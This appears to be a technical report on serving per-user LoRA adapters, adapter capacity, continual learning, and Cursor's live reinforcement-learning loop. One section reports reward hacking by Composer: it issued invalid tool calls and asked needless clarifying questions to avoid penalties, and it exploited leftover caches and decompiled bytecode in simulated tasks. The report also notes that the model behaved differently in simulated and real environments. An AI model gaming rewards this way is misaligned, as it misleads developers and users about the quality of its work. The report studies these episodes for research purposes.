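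Under the same latency limits, LoRAServe handled up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA with adapters assigned to servers at random or in order of rank, or served the same traffic with up to 50% fewer GPUs. Company X's existing placement resembled the random assignment. The gains were smaller against Toppings, a newer system that balances load request by request, with up to 20% more requests and 17% fewer GPUs. But Toppings keeps every adapter on every server, and LoRAServe reduced the adapter storage each server needed by a factor of up to 16.

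Most of the LoRAServe experiments used only four servers running a 7-billion-parameter model, and the production trace covered only five adapters, which the team divided into 50 to 200 artificial ones. LoRAServe also solves a problem that mainly affects organisations. A provider offering personal versions could give everybody the same rank, and no five individuals would generate 70% of the traffic. But that provider also couldn't rely on keeping a few popular adapters in GPU memory.

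### Why sparse models make adapters large

All of the systems above were tested on models without experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert has its own matrices, and a full set of adapters needs an A and a B for each matrix. The server has to store them all because the model might route any token to any expert.

DeepSeek V3 has 257 experts, counting the shared one, in each of 58 layers, and each expert has three matrices measuring 7,168 by 2,048 or the reverse. At rank 16:

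adapter for one matrix: 16 × (7,168 + 2,048) = 147,456 weights

adapters for one expert: 3 × 147,456 = 442,368 weights

adapters for all experts: 442,368 × 257 × 58 ≈ 6.6 billion weights

At the usual 16 bits per weight, one customer's adapter takes up 13.2 gigabytes, about as much as a complete 7-billion-parameter model, but it has only 1% as many parameters as DeepSeek V3. That share is more than twice the 0.45% for the large square matrix, because an adapter's size depends on the sum of a matrix's two dimensions, while the matrix's size depends on their product. Narrow matrices therefore need adapters that are large for their size, and dividing a model into many small experts makes its matrices narrow.

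Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, report the same effect across open models, using rank-64 adapters:

| Model | Experts per layer | Size of model | Size of one adapter | Adapters per 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 16 GB | 0.21 GB | 474 |
| Llama 3 70B | none | 140 GB | 1.05 GB | 95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 94 GB | 1.69 GB | 59 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 32 | 40 GB | 1.58 GB | 63 |
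| Qwen3 30B | 128 | 60 GB | 6.18 GB | 16 |

Qwen3 30B is less than half the size of Llama 3 70B, but its adapters are nearly six times as large, at a tenth of the model's size. When too few adapters fit on the GPUs, requests wait until another conversation ends and frees space. In a test with 256 adapters on Mixtral, the 95th-percentile time to first token rose to hundreds of seconds when memory was tightest.

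InfiniLoRA moves the expert adapters to separate GPUs. At each layer, the GPUs running the base model send their intermediate results over a fast network to this adapter server, which computes xAB and sends it back. Meanwhile, the base model's GPUs read and multiply the experts' weights, so most of the round trip adds no delay. The provider can also add memory for adapters without running another copy of the base model. But in one experiment, the basic version increased the wait for the slowest first tokens from 0.78 to 0.99 seconds. The wait improved only after the team overlapped the communication with other work, loaded adapters layer by layer and rewrote the kernels.

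With those changes, InfiniLoRA handled on average 3.05 times as many requests as S-LoRA on the same number of GPUs while meeting strict latency limits. Total output rose by only 7.3% on average, so the benefit is mostly shorter queues rather than cheaper tokens. The tests used simulated customers, at most 16 GPUs, and models far smaller than DeepSeek V3.

A developer can also make the adapters smaller. *HELLoRA* (May 2026) describes a training method that adds adapters only to the experts that the router chooses most often. It reports that this made training about 1.9 times as fast as ordinary LoRA on OLMoE, a small open model. Smaller adapters should also save memory in serving, though the model might perform worse for a customer whose work depends on rarely used experts.

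Adapting only the attention component, and not the experts, reduces adapter size the most. Sheng and colleagues describe this as the typical way to apply LoRA. Every token passes through the same attention matrices, so the adapter does not grow with the number of experts. DeepSeek V3 has five main attention matrices in each of its 61 layers. Rank-16 adapters for all of them have about 97 million weights and take up 0.19 gigabytes, one sixty-eighth the size of the expert adapters.

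| A personal version of DeepSeek V3 | Parameters | Size | Time to load at 10 GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fork | 671 billion | 671 GB | 67 seconds |
| Rank-16 adapters on all experts | 6.6 billion | 13.2 GB | 1.3 seconds |
| Rank-16 adapters on attention only | 97 million | 0.19 GB | 0.02 seconds |

### When everyone in the batch has a different adapter

Slowdowns were small in the 2023 experiments because the batches were small. Punica's 32 rank-16 adapters total about 2.6 gigabytes, against roughly 13 for the base model, so reading them adds about a fifth to the memory traffic. A frontier model needs a much larger batch to run efficiently, about 5,400 sequences for DeepSeek V3. If each sequence uses a different person's adapter, the server has to read 5,400 adapters in every pass, each for only one sequence.

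Even the attention-only adapters then total about 1,050 gigabytes, more than the base model's 671. At its rated memory speed, the eight-chip B200 server takes 10.5 milliseconds to read the base model and another 16.4 to read the adapters. (The model and adapters together would not fit in one such server, but spreading the batch over several does not change the proportions.) A pass would therefore take about two and a half times as long as without adapters, and the cost per token would rise by the same factor.

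That is a good price for a personal version of a frontier model, given that the theoretical penalty for a private fork serving one sequence at a time is a factor of about 300. At the lower multiple, a personal version would cost about $0.40 per million output tokens if serving the shared model costs $0.156, as in the earlier estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Storing the adapters at 8 bits would reduce the multiple to about 1.8, though 6 of Tran and Yu's 24 accuracy checks failed with adapters stored at 8 or 4 bits. The cost would also fall if people ran several agents at once, since all of a person's agents use the same adapter.

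Expert adapters are much harder to serve. Each token uses only nine experts per layer, so the extra memory reads are tolerable, but the adapters for 5,400 people would fill 71 terabytes of GPU memory. They are practical for an organisation because thousands of its sequences share one set. For individuals using a model this sparse, attention-only adapters are the realistic choice unless far fewer experts need adapting.

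Some memory products save notes about each user as text instead of using a personal adapter. DeepSeek V3 compresses its KV cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, so reading an attention-only adapter takes as long as reading the cache for roughly 2,800 tokens. A personal adapter therefore reduces memory traffic during generation only if it replaces notes longer than that.

### Cheaper base models and slower adapters

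Adapters also add a delay that has little to do with their size. Multiplying by A and B requires extra kernels at each of a model's matrices, and each kernel has to start, wait for the previous one and finish. On an H100, Tran and Yu measured about 13 microseconds for this sequence, although reading the adapter's weights takes only about one. The delay stays the same when the base model gets faster, so it slows faster models by a larger percentage. On part of a Blackwell GPU, a single rank-64 adapter increased Qwen3 8B's time per token by 16% when the base model used 16-bit weights, 26% at 8 bits and 43% at 4 bits. Providers are moving to low precision to save money, but they lose some of that saving when they serve an adapter.

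Tran and Yu's system, EpiLoRA, hides most of the delay by changing the order of the work. Existing software usually multiplies by W first and handles the adapter afterwards. But the GPU needs the small result xA only when it writes the layer's output. EpiLoRA begins computing xA first, starts the large multiplication while that is still running, and adds the adapter's contribution in the final step. On an H100, this reduced the time the adapter added to one layer of Qwen3 8B from 53 microseconds to 12, compared with about 120 for the base model's own multiplications.

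For a single request, EpiLoRA took up to 24% less time per token than the fastest version of vLLM. With 32 customers in a batch, it produced 5% to 9% more tokens on seven of the nine combinations of GPU and model. The gain shrinks in larger batches because the fixed delays matter less there. Tran and Yu tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the effect on a large mixture-of-experts model is unknown.

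### Caches, idle adapters and storage

Many requests to a product begin with the same text, such as lengthy standing instructions from its developer. When everyone uses the same weights, the server can process that text once and reuse the KV cache. Customers who share a base model but have different adapters need separate caches, even for identical text. An adapter on the attention matrices changes the cached keys and values, and an adapter anywhere else changes the input to every later layer.

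For DeepSeek V3, a cache of 10,000 tokens of instructions takes up about 0.7 gigabytes. Everyone using the shared model can use the same copy. If 5,400 people each had a personal adapter, the server would have to process the instructions 5,400 times and store 3.8 terabytes of caches. It would also have to recompute each person's cache whenever their adapter was updated. An organisation whose staff all use one adapter can still share caches among them.

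Some systems try to save memory by sharing caches more freely. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how providers run language models, describes one that reuses cached results when different users' prompts are only similar. According to the survey, sharing caches between customers creates serious privacy and security risks. A provider that sells personal or company versions has more reason than most to avoid these risks, because its customers have trusted it with private data.

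Rarely used adapters are a smaller problem than idle forks, because they load from main memory or disk much faster. Loading an attention-only adapter from disk takes about as long as one normal pass through the model, so its owner wouldn't notice. Loading a full set of expert adapters takes more than a second, which people would notice at the start of every session. The server can hide some of this delay by predicting who is about to write. *LLMs in Cloud* cites Predictive-LoRA, a 2026 system that forecasts demand for each adapter and loads it in advance. Prediction should work reasonably well for people with regular office hours and less well for everyone else. *LLMs in Cloud* also cites a system that compresses thousands of adapters so they all fit in main memory.

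Disk space costs very little. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing attention-only adapters for a million users costs about $3,900 a month, and storing expert adapters costs about $264,000, or 26 cents per user per month. Main memory is scarcer. The servers in the InfiniLoRA experiments had two terabytes each, enough for about 10,000 attention-only adapters or 150 sets of expert adapters. To keep every user's adapters in main memory, where a GPU can load them quickly, a service with a million users would need a hundred such servers for attention-only adapters, a small fleet for a company of that size, and more than 6,000 for expert adapters.

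## Can a small adapter hold what a deployed model needs to learn?

Serving a separate version of a model to each person or company is cheap if an adapter can hold what that version learns, but expensive if each version needs its own full copy of the model. The evidence suggests that adapters have enough capacity for habits, procedures and almost anything a model learns from rewards. They store long lists of exact facts poorly, and they are too small for billions of tokens of new text.

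### How much training data fits

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B. The training data was either up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages, or a much smaller set of questions with worked answers (73 million tokens for code, 103 million for maths). The table gives the best score for full fine-tuning and for the largest adapter tested, which had rank 256.

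| Training data | Test | Adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | Programming | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical text | School maths | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Questions and answers about code | Programming | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Questions and answers about maths | School maths | 63.4% | 64.2% |

On raw code, the adapter needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match full fine-tuning on 4 billion. Adapters of more typical rank also fell short on the code questions, scoring 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes through the data. Biderman and colleagues measured how full fine-tuning had changed each matrix and found that the changes had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, which likely explains the gap. But the adapters usually forgot less than full fine-tuning did.

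*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reached a more favourable conclusion by examining how adapter size relates to dataset size. The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and measured prediction error. On datasets typical of the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, high-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning, provided the learning rate was about ten times as high. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve until they ran out of capacity, then learned more slowly. Large training batches hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank.

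Baseten (2025) saw the same pattern in a commercial task, writing clinical notes. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning even with 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind.

Thinking Machines cites two figures that give a rough estimate of how much an adapter can learn. Networks can store about 2 bits per parameter after very long training, and a typical dataset contains about 1 bit per token that the model could not already predict. The attention-only adapter for DeepSeek V3 in the previous section has 97 million parameters, so it could store the new information in at most about 190 million tokens. Someone who exchanged 20,000 tokens a day with an assistant would take about 26 years to produce that many.

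Adapters are therefore too small mainly in two cases where full weight updates are affordable: when a developer trains the model all its users share on billions of tokens of recent text, and when a large company trains its own version on billions of tokens of its code.

### The trouble with attention-only adapters

Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone learned clearly less than adapters on the rest of the network. Adapter size doesn't explain the gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than one with 240 million parameters on the other layers. The result also held for Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model, and for reinforcement learning. This is a problem for cheap personal versions, because attention-only adapters take the least memory on a very sparse model.

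The same experiments suggest a way to shrink the adapters. Qwen3 uses eight experts per token, so the team divided the rank of each expert's adapter by eight. Doing the same for DeepSeek V3 would reduce rank 16 to rank 2 and shrink a full set of expert adapters from 13.2 gigabytes to about 1.6. The total for 5,400 simultaneous users would fall from 71 terabytes to about 9, roughly the memory of six eight-chip B200 servers. At $2 per GPU per hour, each user's share would cost about 2 cents an hour while the model is generating text for them. That is close to the cost of the tokens themselves at the rates used earlier, so a better personal adapter looks affordable, but nobody in these sources has tried this method on a model of that size.

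### Why learning from rewards takes so little space

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a program or a person scores the result. The usual algorithms make the attempt more or less likely, depending on whether its score was above or below average. The model produced the attempt itself, so the only new information is the score. If the only possible scores are "right" and "wrong", each attempt supplies at most one bit of new information, even if it runs to thousands of tokens.

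Thinking Machines worked this out for a run on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each:

information to learn: 10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

room in a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B: 3 million parameters × 2 bits = 6 million bits

A rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, has nearly 20 times the capacity it needs, and in the experiments it matched full fine-tuning. Feedback in a deployed product often has this form. A programmer who accepts or rejects 200 suggestions a day supplies about 73,000 bits a year. Baseten's *Write small, learn forever* (2025) concludes that the bottleneck is almost always how fast a developer can extract useful signal from the data, not the adapter's capacity.

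In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on a school maths test by adjusting only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. Thirteen numbers cannot contain much mathematics, so the training must have brought out ability that the model already had. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen2.5 in its main maths experiments because the model's developers had already trained it on data that improves its maths. Thirteen parameters would probably not be enough to teach a skill the base model lacks.

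Extra rank can also do harm. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning set-up in which high-rank adapters abruptly collapsed. It attributes the difference from Thinking Machines' results to a combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and other settings. A developer therefore can't rely on a large rank being the safe choice.

### Exact facts are harder

In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well adapters store facts. They trained adapters of ranks 2 to 1,024 on invented phone books and on false statements that contradict what a model knows, such as "Paris is in Italy". The sets of facts were small, from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Higher-rank adapters stored more, but at any fixed rank recall fell as the set grew, and low-rank adapters failed first.

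That is far below an adapter's theoretical capacity. Twenty thousand tokens of names and numbers contain at most a few hundred thousand bits, and even a rank-2 adapter on these 8-billion-parameter models should have room for more than a million. The limit seems to be how efficiently ordinary training stores facts in the adapter. The form of the training data made a large difference. When the team added summaries, rewrites and question-answer pairs to the text of a research paper, Llama's score on questions about the paper rose from 3.2 to 6.8.

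Splitting facts among several small adapters helped only when the system used the right adapter for each query. With perfect selection, small adapters recalled a 64,000-token phone book that was too much for a single large adapter with the same total number of parameters. In a separate test on research papers, Back and colleagues selected adapters by text similarity, as a retrieval system would, and the results could be worse than with one adapter for everything. They conclude that adapters are rarely enough on their own and work best alongside retrieval. For the coding assistant, that would mean training the habit of using pathlib into the weights and looking up the project's 400 file locations in a document.

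### Other places to store what a model learns

A sparse memory layer is a large table that replaces one of a model's ordinary layers. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a table with a million slots, and each token looks up the few dozen that match it best. To teach the model a fact, they change only the 500 or so slots that the fact uses heavily and ordinary text uses rarely. After a 1.3-billion-parameter model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time this way, its score on a separate set of general questions was 11% lower, compared with 71% lower with an adapter and 89% lower with full fine-tuning.

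Five hundred slots take up about a megabyte, so a provider could in principle store each user's changes separately, though Lin and colleagues tested only one shared model. The method requires a model with such a table, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding memory layers to already trained models, and likewise reports fast learning with little forgetting.

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a short KV cache, called a Cartridge, to stand in for a set of documents. The model generates practice conversations about the documents, and the team then adjusts the cache until the model answers as if the full documents were in its context window. On long-document tests, Cartridges matched the full text with 38.6 times less memory. A server can load one like any other cache, without special software for adapters. Enlarging the adapters lowered accuracy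 on a general knowledge test from 54.7% to 45.3%, while enlarging the Cartridges lowered it only to 54.3%.

The drawback is the cost of training a cartridge, which for Llama 8B took about 30 minutes on eight H100s, or $8 at $2 per GPU per hour. That is reasonable for a company handbook but expensive for one person's nightly update. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends the method to large document collections.

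A network can generate adapters without a separate training run for each one. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a 309-million-parameter network that takes a document, as processed by the target model, and outputs a rank-8 adapter in under a second. Using the adapter without the text, the model reached 82.5% of the score it achieved with the text in its context. *vSFT* (2026) uses such a network to update an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's verbal feedback.

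*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) found that 46% of wrong answers were correct answers to another question about the same passage, and that accuracy fell sharply when several documents' adapters were active together. When a generated adapter stored notes about a user, it scored 39.1%, compared with 39.0% for the same notes as text. It saved few tokens because records of past conversations stayed in the prompt. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) reduces the problem of accumulating adapters by combining documents inside the network that generates the adapter, so that it produces a single adapter of fixed size.

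Other designs build a small learning module into the model. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) describes one called Titans, whose module adjusts its own weights as the model reads. Surprising text causes larger changes, and the module gradually forgets older material. Serving such a module would be like serving a KV cache of fixed size, with a separate copy for each conversation and the remaining weights shared by all. In mid-2025, Eyuboglu and colleagues noted that these designs required training a model from scratch, had not been validated at large scale, and recalled details less well than ordinary attention.

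### Would good notes do the same job?

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that a model can learn on the job without any of these methods. At the end of each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in its context window, along with detailed documentation that it can search later. In the essay's example, the window holds a million tokens, half of them reserved for the current task. Ten tasks a day, each producing 1,000 tokens of memories, would fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which could compress the old notes and continue. Developers could also train a model to write useful notes by rewarding it when a fresh copy performs better with them.

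Text has the practical advantage, which the essay touches on, that a new model can read its predecessor's notes, whereas an adapter fits only the base model it was trained on. A provider that updated its shared model every week would have to retrain every customer's adapter each time or keep old base models running.

But the 50-day budget of 500,000 tokens takes up about 35 gigabytes per user in DeepSeek V3's cache format, some 180 times as much as an attention-only adapter. The essay calls its figures close to a worst case, since most memories could be short pointers to documents on disk.

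In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel objects that some things cannot be learned from notes. In his example, a student tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next student, also a beginner, reads the notes before trying. No set of notes will let the last student play well at the first attempt, however long the line of students, because the skill has to build up in one brain. Patel expects the same of many skills that AI systems will need at work.

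The comparison is persuasive for skills the model lacks. But a language model usually has some relevant skill already, and a page of notes about the specifics of its new setting may be most of what it needs.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on both positions. Qwen3 8B was given a stream of 100 scenarios, each with several rules to follow. Another model had three attempts to trick Qwen into breaking a rule, and adapted its attacks as it went. One version of Qwen kept a log of past attacks and feedback in its context window. Others trained a rank-32 adapter during the stream, using one of three algorithms. Two of these, PPO and REINFORCE++, learned only from pass-or-fail scores. In the third, self-distillation, the model learned from a copy of itself that was also shown written feedback.

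| Method | Success on scenarios not yet seen | Loss on earlier scenarios | Success on all scenarios at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Log in the context window | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| Adapter, REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| Adapter, PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| Adapter, self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The final column overstates how well the trained versions did, because it includes scenarios they had practised on. The first column is the better test, and there self-distillation still scored more than twice as high as the log. This supports Patel, since the log contained the feedback but the model could not use it to behave better. It also shows that an adapter could hold the new skill.

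It is weaker evidence against the kind of notes the essay proposes. The log held up to 20,000 tokens of raw records and dropped the oldest when it was full. Nobody asked the model to work out general lessons, and it had no documents to search. The log was a weak baseline, since the model did slightly worse with it than with no log at all. Fallah and colleagues also tested only one small model on one task, and a frontier model would probably make better use of its notes.

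Better comparisons are becoming possible. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found no good benchmark for how well frontier systems improve with experience, so they built one, *Continual Learning Bench*. For now, text seems better for facts that change or need to be exact, and weight updates seem better for behaviour that a model fails to adopt even when the instructions are in its context.

### Does learning cost more in a general model?

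O'Neill and Partridge, who work at Baseten, think the choice of store matters less than how broad the model's knowledge is meant to be, because "the cost of continual learning scales with generality." A network's parts share internal representations. If training changes how one part represents danger, another part that relied on the old representation stops working properly. The more a model has learned, the more connections each update can break, and they believe the work of keeping everything consistent grows faster than the model's scope. A model that handles only insurance claims can change freely because an update can damage little else. They therefore expect thousands and eventually millions of specialised models, with a router choosing among them.

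Baseten would profit from a world of specialised models, because it sells the infrastructure for training and serving customers' own models. The essay ends by describing the tools such a world would need, which Baseten says it is building. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the essay contains no measurements, so its claim that cost grows faster than linearly with generality is a conjecture.

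The argument is also weaker for separate versions than for shared updates. O'Neill and Partridge say the brain copes by freezing the interface between its parts and learning around it. An adapter on a frozen base model does much the same, and the base can be as general as the developer likes. The problem they describe is most serious when one set of weights has to store everything learned from every user.

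A version for one user or company doesn't always have a narrow job either. One person may ask an assistant about tax, cooking and Python in the same afternoon. O'Neill and Partridge themselves say the hard case is a model that works like an employee, with a wide range of duties and instructions it receives only once. Narrowing the model's scope would make that case easier mainly by dropping some of its duties.

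## How quickly can new weights be trained and put into service?

In March 2026, Cursor needed about five hours to turn its users' reactions into a new version of its coding model. By May, Baseten and a start-up called Trajectory could put a newly trained adapter into service in about an hour. Computing and copying the weights probably took little of Cursor's five hours. Collecting enough feedback and checking the result are harder to speed up.

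### Cursor's five-hour loop

The first model Cursor trained on live users' responses was Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). The programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion, and Cursor uses those choices as rewards for reinforcement learning.

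Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a much larger model that works as an agent, reading code, editing files and running commands. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor trained it further on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated programming sessions.

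Jackson and colleagues point out that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Training on real use avoids this problem. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can also sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in each.

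Each cycle of the live loop starts with the version of Composer that users currently have. The editor records how users respond to the model's work, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions. A data pipeline converts the responses into rewards, and the training system then updates all of the model's weights without using an adapter. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the checkpoint shows no significant regressions, it replaces the old one and collection starts again.

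Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2, by giving them to different groups of users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time users wait | −10.3% |

The gains are modest, but a product with this much traffic would benefit from even a small improvement several times a month. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the margins of error or the number of updates behind the changes, so the table doesn't show how much a single five-hour cycle achieves.

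### Why the feedback has to be fresh

Training data is on-policy when the model being trained is the same version that generated it. Cursor ships new checkpoints often mainly to keep its data fully or almost fully on-policy, because feedback on an old checkpoint becomes less useful once a new one exists.

The reason lies in how reinforcement learning calculates an update. In its basic form:

change in weights ∝ average of [(reward − typical reward) × gradient of the log-probability of the response]

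The last term is the direction of weight change that would make that response more likely. The average is reliable only if each response appears in the data about as often as the model itself would produce it.

Suppose the coding assistant from the first section uses os.path in 80% of cases, and programmers who want pathlib keep rejecting it. One update cuts this to 30%. Training on the same rejections again would push just as hard against os.path, even though the assistant now uses it much less, and the assistant might stop using it even in older projects that need it. Jackson and colleagues cite this kind of over-optimisation as one reason they avoid old data.

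A developer can try to correct for the mismatch by weighting each old response by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. But a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If the new model gives each token of a 1,000-token response a 1% higher probability, the ratio is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000, and that one response would outweigh the rest of the batch. In practice the differences partly cancel out because some tokens become less likely, but agent sessions can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

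Fresh data from real users is noisy too. In a simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, which helps show whether an attempt was good or the task was just easy. A real user asks once and gets one answer, so if the user is happy, the model may have done well or the request may have been simple. Cursor compensates for this noise by using very large batches.

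Staying on-policy also wastes hardware. In simulated training, one group of GPUs generates sessions while another computes updates, and both run continuously. By the time the trainer uses a session, the model that generated it may be a few versions out of date, but Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs inference for Composer's training, says that keeping every chip busy more than makes up for this. The live loop can't overlap the two steps without letting its data go stale, so its training GPUs spend long periods idle, according to Cassano.

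For these reasons, Cursor still does most of its training in simulation. A live loop also needs a model people already want to use, because a bad one would drive away the users whose feedback the loop depends on.

### How Composer gamed its rewards

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two episodes of this in the live loop.

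The first problem began with a data-cleaning step that seemed reasonable. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor discarded any example in which the call was invalid. On a hard task, failing with valid calls made Composer less likely to repeat that attempt, while an invalid call carried no penalty. Training therefore made Composer more likely to produce invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls in the data and counting them as failures.

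In the second, Composer could avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from its edits, so it could lose reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made asking another question a net loss, and the share of responses containing edits began to drop steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

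Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work will notice, and each attempted hack becomes a bug report. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* supports the point about simulation. In one type of simulated task, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. It once recovered the signature of a deleted function from a leftover Python cache, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents.

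The second half is less convincing. A polite question looks like good service to the user who gets it, and the problem shows up only in data from thousands of users. A loop that ships an update every five hours therefore needs people monitoring drift in behaviour as well as a test before each release.

### How far the Cursor case reaches

Cursor has shown that a company can update a very large shared model several times a day, though the evidence is Cursor's own account, and its model, Composer, does one kind of work inside one product. Baseten (2026) considers continual learning "essentially solved" for tasks with a fixed prompt template and a well-defined output. Composer's work is broader than that, but whether an edit survives in the code is a quick and fairly reliable measure of its quality. A general assistant has no similar measure for medical advice or a business plan.

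The five-hour cycle also depends on tasks being short. Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit. If agents return to the user only every few hours, feedback will arrive later, and Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen its cycle again for this reason. That feedback should be clearer, though, since the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, where the volume of feedback would limit how often the model could be updated. If an update needs five billion tokens and an average session has 100,000, each update would need 50,000 sessions. A company whose 500 programmers each run ten sessions a day would supply them in ten working days. One programmer working at the same rate would take about 20 years, so Cursor's loop can't simply be scaled down to train a version for one person.

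Richer feedback would reduce those numbers. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method that corrects individual mistakes within a long session. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training system inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It records the model's next-token probabilities with the hint present, then trains the model to produce them without it. One mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward, but this method shows which step was wrong and what to do instead. It is a form of the self-distillation that did best in the CLaaS experiment in the previous section. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) reports that Trajectory's founder, Ronak Malde, also favours it for learning from production, though training can diverge in long sessions with many tool calls.

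It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Composer 2.5 was an ordinary numbered release on the same Kimi K2.5 base, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an outside account, put its performance close to that of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of their price. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceX's AI division had trained its own Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build at the start of December. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes another numbered release, which went through a supplemental training run, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

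### An hourly pipeline for adapters

Trajectory sells continual learning as a service. It collects records of how a customer's product behaves in use, identifies failures and retrains the model to correct them. Baseten's *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era* describes what happens to each new version after training.

After a training run saves a LoRA adapter to storage, Baseten merges the adapter into the base model. The base model's format can complicate the merge. Some models store three attention matrices as a single block, so each part of the adapter has to be merged into the matching part of that block. In a common 4-bit format, small groups of weights share a scaling factor, which the merge has to account for. In a mixture-of-experts model, every expert needs its own merge, so a full set of expert adapters for DeepSeek V3 would require nearly 45,000 merges.

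A mistake here may produce a model that runs normally but gives slightly worse answers. In a continual-learning loop, those answers become training data for the next round, so the damage carries over to later models. Baseten checks every merged checkpoint with tests designed for the model's architecture.

Next, a tool called Truss packages the merged model with its software dependencies and serving settings, which engineers would otherwise have to do by hand every hour. Baseten then validates the package against its serving software, which reduces the precision of the layers that tolerate it, adjusts the model for long contexts and adds speculative decoding. Not every checkpoint works with all of these changes. In ordinary deployment, a failure at this stage delays a release once a quarter, but with hourly updates failures become routine, and the system has to catch them without human help.

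When a checkpoint passes, Baseten splits the customer's traffic between it and the old version, compares the results, and promotes the new version only if it does better. Baseten also records which version answered each request, when that version went live, and which training run produced it. Trajectory needs these records to tell which feedback is on-policy.

The hour covers the steps from finished adapter to live endpoint. A correction takes longer than that to reach everyone because the adapter has to be trained first and the new version compared with the old one afterward. The time needed for a statistically reliable comparison depends mostly on traffic.

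Merging also loses the main economic advantage of adapters. During a comparison, the customer has two full models loaded, each with only part of the traffic. Baseten lists unmerged serving as its next step and says it merges for now to be sure of getting the architecture right. The pipeline therefore suits products with many users but could not yet provide cheap versions for individual users.

### What a weight change breaks

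A serving system tuned for one set of weights may become slower or more expensive to run when the weights change, even if its output remains good.

The most obvious problem with changing weights during service is that existing KV caches were computed with the old weights. An operator has three options. They can let current conversations finish on the old weights, which means keeping both versions in memory. They can discard the caches and process each conversation again from the start. Or they can keep using the old caches with the new weights, although no one has trained or tested that combination.

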